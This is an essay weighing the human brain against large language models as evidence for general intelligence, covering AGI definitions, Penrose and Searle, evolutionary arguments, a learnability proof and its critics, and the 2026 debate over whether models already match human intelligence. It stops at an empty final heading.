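# The human brain and large language models as sources of intelligence: what the comparison shows and what it does not

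## What is being compared, and what a comparison can support

People on both sides of the argument about machine intelligence compare the human brain with large language models. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, and now often images and code, to continue a sequence. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Some people argue that the brain proves a physical object can be intelligent, so a machine could be too. Others reply that only brains have ever produced human-like intelligence, and they doubt that a much simpler and very different design will do so.

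Both arguments concern cognitive capacity, meaning what a system can work out, learn and do. Consciousness is a separate matter. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that an influential 2023 analysis of nine definitions and case studies of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or machine intelligence of human breadth, left consciousness out of the concept and focused only on performance.

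### How a brain works

Neurons are cells that signal to one another at junctions called synapses. When the signals arriving at a neuron together push its voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse down its output fibre to the synapses at the far end. There the pulse releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Seeing a face or moving a hand involves a pattern of firing across a great many neurons at once, with signals running in both directions between brain regions.

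Learning changes the synapses. If one neuron repeatedly helps to set off another, the connection between them tends to strengthen. Other connections weaken, and the brain grows new ones and removes old ones. Chemicals such as dopamine speed these changes up or slow them down, which is part of why a person can learn to avoid a hot stove after touching it once.

The brain learns while it is in use. In the Microsoft Research podcast *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, host Doug Burger recalls an example from a book by Jeff Hawkins, founder of the research company Numenta. Someone repairs a basement step that was always a few inches off, nearly falls the next time down, and by the fourth descent no longer notices the step. Subutai Ahmad of Numenta adds that a person can absorb such a change without disturbing everything else they know. He also describes the neocortex, the brain's folded outer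 sheet, as roughly 100,000 columns of perhaps 50,000 neurons each, with much the same circuit in every column. Numenta theorizes that each column builds its own complete model of the world, but neuroscientists have not settled whether this is true.

### How a language model works

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers with the same structure. In this design, called the transformer, each layer has two parts. The first, attention, lets each position in the text draw information from other positions (in chat models, only from earlier ones). In "the dog barked because it was hungry", the list for "it" can pick up information from "dog". The second part, a small network, transforms the list at each position separately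 and appears to store much of the model's factual knowledge. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the stack again.

How the model processes a text depends on its weights, the adjustable strengths of the connections in the network. The weights start out random. In pre-training, the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens in a real passage, and an algorithm compares these with the token that actually follows. The lower the probability the model gave that token, the larger the error. The algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

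Developers then train the model further. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, based on people's preferences or on checks by a program, such as whether a maths answer is correct or code runs. Much of this training now targets the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer and can read back as it continues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the effect with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model considered pencils and candles before reaching the correct answer, a coffee bean.

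Neurons loosely resemble the nodes of an artificial network, and brains and networks both learn by changing the strength of connections, but they do so on very different time scales. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, lists biological learning that takes seconds (getting used to a noise), hours (adapting a movement), years, and, if evolution counts, millennia. For language models it lists only two time scales, a long pre-training and then use, during which the weights stay fixed. This slightly oversimplifies, because reinforcement learning comes in between and developers often fine-tune a model again after release. The contrast still holds for the basement step, because a model can take account of a correction while it remains in the model's text, but doing so doesn't change the weights.

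### Four things people call the source of intelligence

When someone says that the brain, or the transformer, "produces" intelligence, the word can refer to any of four things.

| Level | Human | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The wiring a newborn starts with | The transformer with random weights |
| Learning process | Growth, experience, schooling | Pre-training, then reinforcement learning |
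| Trained individual | An adult with nothing to write on | The network with its learned weights |
| Individual with tools and a society | That adult with paper, books, colleagues and institutions | The deployed system with code tools, web search, stored notes and other agents |

The rows do not correspond exactly. Evolution shaped the newborn's brain over a very long time, so a human may already have at birth some of what a model has to get from pre-training. Whether pre-training resembles childhood, evolution, or some of each is an open question, and the answer matters a great deal for any comparison of learning speed.

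Suppose a person and a language model each have to solve x² − 46x + 493 = 0. The person writes the quadratic formula from school on a sheet of paper, finds that 46² − 4 × 493 is 144, and gets 29 and 17. The model writes a few lines of code that call an algebra library, runs them with a code tool, and gets the same answers. Compared as individuals with tools, the two do equally well on this problem.

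The tools did different work, though. The person carried out every step and used the paper only to store intermediate results, whereas the model recognised the problem and put it into code, and the library did the algebra. The human counterpart of the library would be a calculator with an equation solver, and the model's counterpart of the paper is its chain of thought. Anyone comparing the trained individuals therefore has to decide which aids to remove. Without paper, code tool or chain of thought, the person must hold 2,116 and 1,972 in mind while subtracting, and the model must answer without writing out any steps. If only the paper and the code tool are removed, the model can still write down intermediate results but the person cannot.

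At a lower level of comparison, the person looks better at learning from few examples. A pupil can learn the formula from dozens of exercises, while a model's pre-training text contains far more algebra than any pupil ever sees. At the level of architecture, neither a newborn nor an untrained transformer can solve the equation, but this doesn't show what either could learn. The pupil and the model both got the formula from other people's writing rather than inventing it.

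In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) use the term "community of knowledge" for the contributions of other people on which even simple parts of a life depend, and they credit written language with making such communities global. Quantum mechanics came out of such a community, so asking why a single model has not produced its equal compares a trained individual with a society. The opposite mistake is to credit a model with the abilities of the system around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with web access and other software, so a score for the system is not necessarily a score for the model.

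*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats a search tool that makes up for unreliable recall, or a very long input that makes up for missing memory, as a workaround that hides a weakness. That is fair if the question is what the trained network can do alone. But an employer deciding whether to hand over a task has no reason to care whether the model needs such help, and few people would pass a test of their own profession without books or colleagues.

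### What counts as general intelligence

General intelligence is, roughly, competence of sufficient breadth and depth across many cognitive domains, with humans as the standard case. "Sufficient" and "many" are vague, and more exact definitions specify them in conflicting ways.

The most abstract definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) the two computer scientists had gathered several dozen definitions from psychology and AI and extracted what recurs in them: an agent interacts with an environment, it succeeds or fails at some goal, and it can adapt to different goals and surroundings. Intelligence, on their formula, "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The mathematical version is a weighted sum:

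$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate (with a limit on total reward), and V is the reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simpler environments count for more, and one that needs ten extra bits has about a thousandth of the weight. The formula does not include humans, brains, learning data or energy. Legg and Hutter considered adding limits on resources and judged the addition superfluous or wrong. Because the measure is so general, nobody can compute the sum. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, and sets out to approximate it. The measure also has no threshold score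 above which an agent counts as general.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) contrasts definitions of intelligence based on performance with that of François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzles. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so for him the resources it uses to learn matter. Much of the disagreement about brains and language models depends on which kind of definition is used. Suppose a model needs a library of text to learn what a child picks up from a few examples. That difference doesn't count against the model if intelligence is defined by performance, but it is what Chollet wants to measure.

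Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human cognition behind most modern IQ tests, and give ten of them 10 per cent each: knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. In 2025 they gave GPT-4 a total of 27 per cent and GPT-5 a total of 57 per cent. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Stronger models have followed, so these scores are of historical interest, but their unevenness shows why a profile of abilities is more informative than a total. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth scores 90 under a plain average and zero under a geometric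 mean, which multiplies the scores together. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues for averaging that penalises very low scores more heavily, because in people an extreme deficit in one faculty usually impairs the whole. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that their total can mislead by hiding such a deficit.

The most common definition in public argument is looser and counts a system as generally intelligent if it can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can. The phrase "a human" is ambiguous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes one definition that requires the level of a typical human in most professions and another that requires the level of the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The definitions collected in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) similarly range from the average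 person to the most intelligent one.

On a third reading, "a human" means a composite who can do whatever some human somewhere can do, such as speak every language, practise law and surgery, and prove theorems in topology. No person has ever met that standard, so under it only humanity as a whole, not an individual brain, is an example of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly exclude the composite. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, and that even a fixed one would describe adaptation to a narrow range of tasks.

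Aguilera Briones points out that a phrase like "better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort. Access includes the use of paper or a code tool, as discussed earlier. This partly explains why competent people can look at the same models and disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Four academics now say it has, in an argument that Erika Johnson summarises for UC San Diego.

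### Three claims about the brain, and a bird

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) separates human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which achieves as much as ours by whatever means. People who use the brain as evidence often confuse the two by failing to separate three claims. The possibility claim is that the brain shows human-level intelligence can exist in a physical system. The uniqueness claim is that the brain is the only known thing that produces human-level intelligence. The requirement claim is that some feature of the brain is necessary for it.

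An engineer who wanted to build a flying machine in 1850 could tell from a single pigeon that an object heavier than air can fly under its own power, but not whether the engineer's own machine would ever fly or how many decades the work would take.

The claim "only birds fly" is about everything other than birds, so observing more pigeons doesn't support it, but finding one bat refutes it. "Only animals fly" was true until people built aircraft, so a claim of this kind has to be understood as of a particular date. It also needs a fixed criterion, and the criterion for intelligence has tended to change. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts how chess, long a stand-in for thinking, lost that role after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

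"Flight requires feathers" and "flight requires flapping" are harder to test. Watching pigeons cannot settle either claim, because every pigeon has feathers and flaps. Bats show that feathers are unnecessary, since they fly without them. Flapping was shown to be unnecessary only when engineers divided its work between a rigid wing, which holds the machine up, and a propeller, which pushes it forward. Aircraft still need an upward force at least equal to their weight, and we know from physics why no flying machine can do without it. Showing that a feature is required therefore takes cases that lack it, or a theory of what it does.

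Arguments about the brain often infer that a feature is necessary for intelligence because every agreed example of intelligence has it. Fellous and colleagues observe that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and they hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence. The observation alone does not support that conclusion, because every agreed example also has a metabolism and grew from living cells, and the same reasoning would make those necessary too. Fellous and colleagues also argue that an agent that acts on its surroundings, and changes in response to them, gains experience from which it can build an understanding of them. Researchers can test this claim about how bodies help learners by studying learners without bodies.

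## The brain as proof that human-level intelligence is possible

Written out in steps, the possibility claim rests on three premises:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. The human brain produces it by physical processes.
3. What one physical system does, another could do, including one that people build.

If all three hold, people could in principle build something with general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has made this argument for years. Hassabis et al. (2017), in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, called the brain "the only existing proof that such an intelligence is even possible". In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he still describes it as "the only existence proof that we know of so far".

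Both sentences join the possibility claim to the uniqueness claim. In 2017 Hassabis et al. drew practical advice from the two claims, reasoning that the space of possible designs is vast and few of them work, so engineers should study the one that does. *AI and Neuroscience* (Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick, 2017) gave an example of this approach succeeding. Resting rats replay the brain activity of an earlier run through a maze, and DeepMind built the same principle into DQN, a program that learned Atari games partly by reviewing stored experience. This advice about where to search could be good even if many designs unlike the brain would also work.

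The first premise is true by definition as long as humans set the standard, but what it means depends on how high that standard is. Hassabis now sets a very high one, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He suggests testing for it by training a model only on material from 1910 or earlier and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. As with the composite human, no single brain meets this standard; only a brain design that billions of people have shared does.

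A great deal of medical evidence supports the second premise. Damage to particular brain regions removes particular abilities, anaesthetics interrupt thought, and stimulating the brain with an electrode during surgery can stop a patient's speech mid-sentence. Someone who believes in a non-physical mind can still reject the premise, but then has to explain why that mind loses its abilities one by one as brain tissue dies.

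The third premise is too strong, since a brick is a physical system and will never do long division. It seems hard to deny that an atom-for-atom duplicate of a working brain would do what the original does, and this supports the weakest form of the possibility claim. Extending the claim to computers requires the further premise that the brain's activity is computable, meaning that a program could reproduce its outputs from its inputs as closely as anyone likes. Hassabis accepts this premise and treats the brain as a biological approximation to a Turing machine, the idealised computer of mathematical theory. Extending the claim to language models requires further premises about transformers and about training on text, and the existence of brains is no evidence for those.

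### Penrose and Searle

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose denies that human reasoning is computable. His argument, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any formal system that is free of contradictions and strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement that the system cannot prove. If a mathematician's reasoning were such a system running as a program, Gödel's method would yield a true statement that the program could not prove. Penrose says the mathematician can see that this statement is true, and he concludes that the mathematician is not the program. He thinks the explanation lies in physics that nobody has yet worked out, and with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff he has proposed that this physics acts in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons.

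The usual reply is that the mathematician can see the statement is true only by knowing that the program is free of contradictions. Nobody can know this about a program that captures all of their own reasoning, and real mathematicians do contradict themselves. A person can prove only that the statement is true if the program is consistent, and a computer can prove that too. Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems in arithmetic that no human mind could ever solve. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) presents a theorem in this tradition that drops the assumption that reasoners are infallible. The theorem places a limit on cognition, so it doesn't support the claim that people escape the limits of machines.

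If Penrose were right, people could do some mathematics that no computer can. It would still be possible to build a machine with human-level intelligence. Penrose thinks the extra process in the brain is physical, so an engineer who understood it could presumably build a device that used it.

The philosopher John Searle made a different objection in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the ones the rules call for, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of it. Searle argues that a computer running a program does only what this man does, so running a program can't be enough for understanding, just as simulating a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Many critics answer that the whole system of man, rules and notes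 might understand Chinese even though the man does not. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and would still not understand a word. Philosophers remain divided.

Searle's Chinese room objection concerns understanding, not performance. He grants that the room's answers are perfect, so no test score could count for or against him. He also accepted that a machine could think, since he regarded the brain as one, and he held that an artefact with the brain's causal powers would also have a mind.

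The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer (2026), in *yes ai is intelligent prove me wrong*, puts the burden of proof on the sceptics. He lists sentences that language models complete correctly, such as one about what to bring if it is raining, and asks how this could fail to be an understanding of conditions and consequences. This won't persuade Searle, who has already conceded that a machine could perform this well without understanding. But Meyer has a fair point against people who infer "it can't do the work" from "it doesn't understand". Under a definition such as Legg and Hutter's, which counts only success at goals, the Chinese room's perfect answers would count in full whether or not anything in it understands Chinese.

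### Copying a brain, or repeating evolution

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave two arguments that artificial intelligence will exist, not just that it could. The first is based on emulation, a simulation close enough to reproduce what the original does. Its premises are that the brain is a machine, that people will before long be able to emulate it, and that if they do, there will be artificial intelligence. Chalmers concluded that there will be artificial intelligence unless something such as a catastrophe or a decision to stop prevents it.

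This argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence. Engineers would scan a brain, record its neurons and connections, and simulate how each neuron responds to its inputs. Penrose would dispute the second premise because he thinks a digital simulation leaves out the process that matters. Searle would dispute the third only if "intelligence" there means a mind rather than a level of performance. The argument has little bearing on language models, because an emulation of an adult brain starts with everything the adult has learned, whereas a transformer has to get its abilities from training.

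Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles, so people probably can too, and before long. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) splits this argument into two versions. One is a general judgement that the problem can't be extremely hard for clever engineers, because a blind process solved it. The other is a method, which is to run evolution again on a computer.

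They estimate the computation needed to simulate evolution by counting neurons. Roughly 10<sup>19</sup> insects, each with as many neurons as a fruit fly, have 10<sup>24</sup> neurons in total, and they allow ten times that for all other animals. Simulating a billion years of this neural activity in one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10<sup>16</sup>. Computers have improved since, but not nearly enough to close a gap of at least fifteen powers of ten.

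An engineer re-running evolution could skip much of what it did. Much of natural selection acted on things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and it often penalised larger brains for the energy they use. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether skipping such work would save five orders of magnitude or twenty-five, so they doubted that this approach would work. Developers of language models have not followed it anyway. Their training algorithm computes which way to shift each weight, whereas evolution relies on chance mutations. The remaining argument is a general one about difficulty, and it rests on the seemingly obvious premise that intelligence can't have been very hard for evolution to produce, since evolution produced it on Earth.

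### Two universes

Two hypothetical universes each have a million planets with life. In the first, nervous systems improve along a smooth path, and 900,000 planets produce a species as intelligent as humans. In the second, almost every path is a dead end, and only one planet produces such a species, by extraordinary luck. On every successful planet, a philosopher observes from the fossil record that evolution produced intelligence. The philosopher in the second universe makes the same observation as the others but would be badly wrong to conclude that intelligence evolves easily.

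Shulman and Bostrom make the contrast more extreme by supposing that, in the hard case, intelligence evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. Because we could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, we were certain to observe that it evolved on Earth. This observation selection effect casts doubt on the inference that intelligence can't be that hard to produce because evolution produced it. It doesn't cast doubt on the claim that human-level intelligence is possible, since a single success proves that, however unlikely it was.

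How serious the threat is depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of some class of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every member of that class, in either universe, comes from a planet where evolution succeeded, so our success doesn't favour either universe. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, one's existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Someone who began by thinking the two universes equally likely would then consider the crowded one 900,000 times as likely as the other.

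That would save the evolution argument, but it creates other problems. With 10<sup>1000</sup> in place of 900,000, no realistic amount of biological evidence could outweigh the effect. The same assumption also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as there was any chance of that being true. Shulman and Bostrom think many people will object to drawing such strong conclusions about the world from so little, so they ask what the biological record can add under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone.

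A trait's presence on Earth can be evidence of how likely it is to evolve if observers could have existed without it. Suppose echolocation occurs either on every planet with observers or on one in a hundred. Humans could have evolved without bats, so finding echolocation here favours the first hypothesis by a hundred to one. The same reasoning applies to intelligence in animals outside our line of descent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved memory and tool use separately from us, and so have crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago. The selection effect guarantees only the lineage that leads to observers, so the existence of these other intelligent animals suggests that getting from a primitive nervous system to a crow's abilities is not very unlikely.

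These animals all inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so the lucky accident could still have been neurons themselves, or some feature of that early nervous system that made it easy to extend. No other lineage has reached human level, which is some evidence that doing so is hard, but the evidence is weakened because the first species to get there may take over the niche and prevent others from following. In a set of slides on the subject, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the step up from crows, octopuses and chimpanzees is hard, or the common ancestor's brain was unusually extensible and we see it only because of the selection effect.

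Timing is a second kind of evidence, and at first it seems to suggest that intelligence rarely evolves. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that there is no reason to expect the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence to be close to the time a planet stays habitable. If it were much shorter, a civilisation would probably have appeared on Earth long ago. So it is more likely to be much longer, in which case most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves, and Earth was lucky.

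The economist Robin Hanson's example of a lock-picker shows how to learn more from the dates. Someone has one hour to pick several locks in a row by trial and error, and we hear only about the attempts that succeed. Some of the locks would normally take ten hours, a hundred hours, or a million years. In the successful attempts, these hard locks all take about the same time, because each had to open early for the attempt to fit into the hour. The time left at the end is about as long as a hard lock typically takes in these attempts. An attempt with a hundred hard locks would therefore finish with only seconds to spare.

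Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will stay habitable for perhaps another billion. Having that much time left suggests that evolution needed few hard steps to produce humans. Hanson calculated that with seven such steps and 1.1 billion years remaining, only 21 per cent of planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. Under the same model, it is unlikely that more than one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

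None of this limits how hard a single step could be. But a rare accident in the origin of life, for example, would not matter to an AI developer, who doesn't need to make living cells. An accident in the design of nervous systems would be more worrying, though the clever animals and the dates together leave less room for one than the selection effect alone did. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolution argument gets moderate support at best under the Self-Sampling Assumption. I would not rate it higher, and the argument supports only the claim that some search process can reach intelligence. That process may be quite unlike training a network on text.

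### Possible in principle, learnable in practice

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant for the sake of argument that cognition is a form of computation, so a computer could in principle do what the brain does. But they claim to prove that no one can feasibly obtain human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data. The claim covers every learning method, present or future, so it is much broader than the limits others have proved for transformers.

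Their proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation with something a human might do in it. From these she has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed length, that satisfies

$$\Pr_{s \sim D}\big(A(s) \in B_s\big) - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \;\ge\; \epsilon(n)$$

In this condition, s is a situation described in at most n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> contains those a human might show in situation s. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 would be human-like, blind guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat that only by ε(n). This margin can be small and can shrink as situations get more complex, though not too fast. She needs to succeed only with a probability that isn't negligible. Her data contain no errors, and a suitable program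 is guaranteed to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that whatever prevents her from succeeding must also prevent real engineers, who have none of these advantages.

To show that her task is intractable, they connect it to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The puzzle consists of strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and one of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver must determine which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this puzzle is intractable.

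Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could give it the puzzle's labelled strings, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the resulting program on new strings. If the program beat chance, the puzzle would be of the first kind, and if repeated attempts failed to beat chance, it would be of the second. A fast learning method would solve a puzzle that has no fast solution, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

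"Intractable" here means NP-hard, that is, at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has proved that such problems lack a fast method, and according to *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a blog post on complexity theory, there isn't yet a viable approach to a proof. The theorem therefore depends on a conjecture, but this is a minor weakness because nearly everyone in the field accepts the conjecture.

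Within months, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy made a more damaging criticism in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). Guerzhoy points out that van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof D is any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly, including the puzzle's strings. A method that learns human behaviour may be useless on the puzzle, in which case we can conclude nothing about human behaviour from the puzzle's difficulty. The proof does establish that no fast method learns every such distribution, but this was already well known.

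Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by applying the proof to a different subject. The mathematics does not depend on the examples being about people. If the examples were instead the photographs and labels of ImageNet, a well-known collection for testing image recognition, the same steps would "prove" that no computer can learn to label the photographs, but computers learned to do so years ago. The steps would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which is a trivial task.

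Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that they do restrict D, since a computer must be able to sample from it efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction is far too loose. It admits behaviour generated by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that no one can learn the pattern, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that. A defender of the proof could point out that people can carry out scrambling procedures when given instructions, but they would do it on paper because their working memory is small, and a learner who saw the paper would have a much easier task. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. Human chess moves, for example, have to follow the rules of chess.

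The idealisations don't make the argument sound either. Perfect data and a low bar make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than the real one, but having to handle an arbitrary D may make it far harder, so her difficulty is not a lower limit on anyone else's. I find this reply convincing, and I think children strengthen it. Under the assumption that van Rooij and colleagues grant, a newborn's brain is a computational learning system. It acquires human-like behaviour in a few years from limited experience because it starts with the right inductive biases, meaning built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others. The theorem was supposed to hold for every learning method, whatever its biases, so this example counts against it even though evolution took a very long time to find those biases and engineers may never find a substitute for them.

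Even a repaired proof would cover less than van Rooij and colleagues claim in the paper's abstract. Dr. Ingenia's program succeeds if it does what a human might do, which is a test of human-like behaviour. A chess program that beats every grandmaster with moves no human would consider fails that test, even though it plays far above human level. Van Rooij and colleagues predict that rigorous tests will keep exposing differences between AI systems and people, and they call the systems "decoys" for anyone who wants to understand the mind. Even if they are right, that would not show that the systems are less capable than people.

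Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, only that the proof leaves the question open. The protein-folding program AlphaFold is a precedent for settling such questions. An average protein could fold in roughly 10<sup>300</sup> ways, and Hassabis notes that trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 known structures which shapes are plausible, and it predicts most new structures in seconds, accurately enough for practical use. It works because real proteins have regularities that an arbitrary search problem lacks, which researchers discovered by training a network and checking its predictions. Hassabis thinks it is an equally open, empirical question whether larger versions of today's models will be enough for general intelligence, and he would not be surprised if it still took a few breakthroughs as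 important as the transformer.

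## Whether language models are now a second example

When Hassabis et al. called the brain the only existing proof of general intelligence in 2017, hardly anyone in AI would have disagreed. By 2025, Pothos and Widdows thought that chatbots appeared to fit traditional notions of intelligence, and they described challenges to the premise that human intelligence is unique. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist) went further in the journal *Nature*. In "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?", they argue that it does. If they are right, the brain is no longer the only existing proof of general intelligence.

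### The argument from behaviour

Chen and colleagues start from the loose definition common in public argument. They require breadth across mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person but has no breadth.

Much of the argument consists of rejecting requirements that people don't meet. As Johnson summarises it, general intelligence doesn't require perfection, because experts make mistakes even in their own fields, or mastery of every subject, because nobody has that. It also need not work the way a brain does or exceed human intelligence. Chen and colleagues answer the familiar complaint that language models confidently assert falsehoods by pointing out that people also defend false memories. They also deny that intelligence requires a body or fast learning. On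 agency, they admit that a model typically acts only when a user asks, and they compare it to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone consulted it.

The Oracle comparison drew criticism in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Will Conner pointed out that some experts think general intelligence includes forming new goals when circumstances change and adapting in pursuit of them. Someone with this view could call the Oracle intelligent but not generally intelligent, so the comparison gives them no reason to change their mind.

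Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for intelligence into three levels. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. It is named after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine can pass for a person in a typed exchange. The expert level requires gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues hold that the best language models have reached the first two levels.

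Passing a Turing test is weaker evidence of intelligence than it looks. Johnson reports that in March 2025 judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. Since a machine can't be more human than a person, the judges must have been responding to something else, perhaps a chatty style. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, adds that it is circular to build a system with a test and then judge it by the same test. Developers train language models to produce text that resembles human writing, so the resemblance shows mainly that the training worked. This objection is weaker at the expert level, where whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on how human it sounds. Salvaggio accepts this for programming, because code can be tested by running it.

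Chen and colleagues infer intelligence from such evidence in the same way that we infer it in other people. We can judge that a colleague understands calculus without examining her brain. We watch her solve problems and explain her steps, and we conclude that she understands it because this explains what we saw better than luck or trickery would. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to machines, and they add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for language models.

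### Good scores and general ability

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their short reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reject both the evidence and the inference. They argue that benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, measure narrow skills under controlled conditions, and that developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on very similar material. They take general intelligence to mean competence that holds up in unfamiliar situations. They cite medical models that kept answering accurately after researchers removed key inputs, which suggests that the models had not been using those inputs. The same models became unstable when the test conditions changed slightly.

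Their economic evidence is weaker. They rely on studies from 2023 to claim that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, but those studies are older than the models that Chen and colleagues have in mind. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI automation will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. But that is a forecast, and it depends on how many tasks firms will find worth automating as well as on what AI can do, so a small gain would not necessarily mean that AI lacks ability.

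Quattrociocchi and colleagues object to the inference from behaviour because similar outputs can come from very different processes. They cite a 1964 experiment in which psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the pigeons went on to sort photographs they had never seen. One reason nobody concludes from this that pigeons can reason abstractly is that they fail at nearly everything else a person can do. The example shows that a small sample of behaviour is poor evidence of general ability, but Chen and colleagues rely on a large and varied sample.

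Quattrociocchi and colleagues weaken their case by also appealing to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. The definition supports their demand for success across many environments, but it takes no account of the inner processes behind that success.

### People and models judging the news

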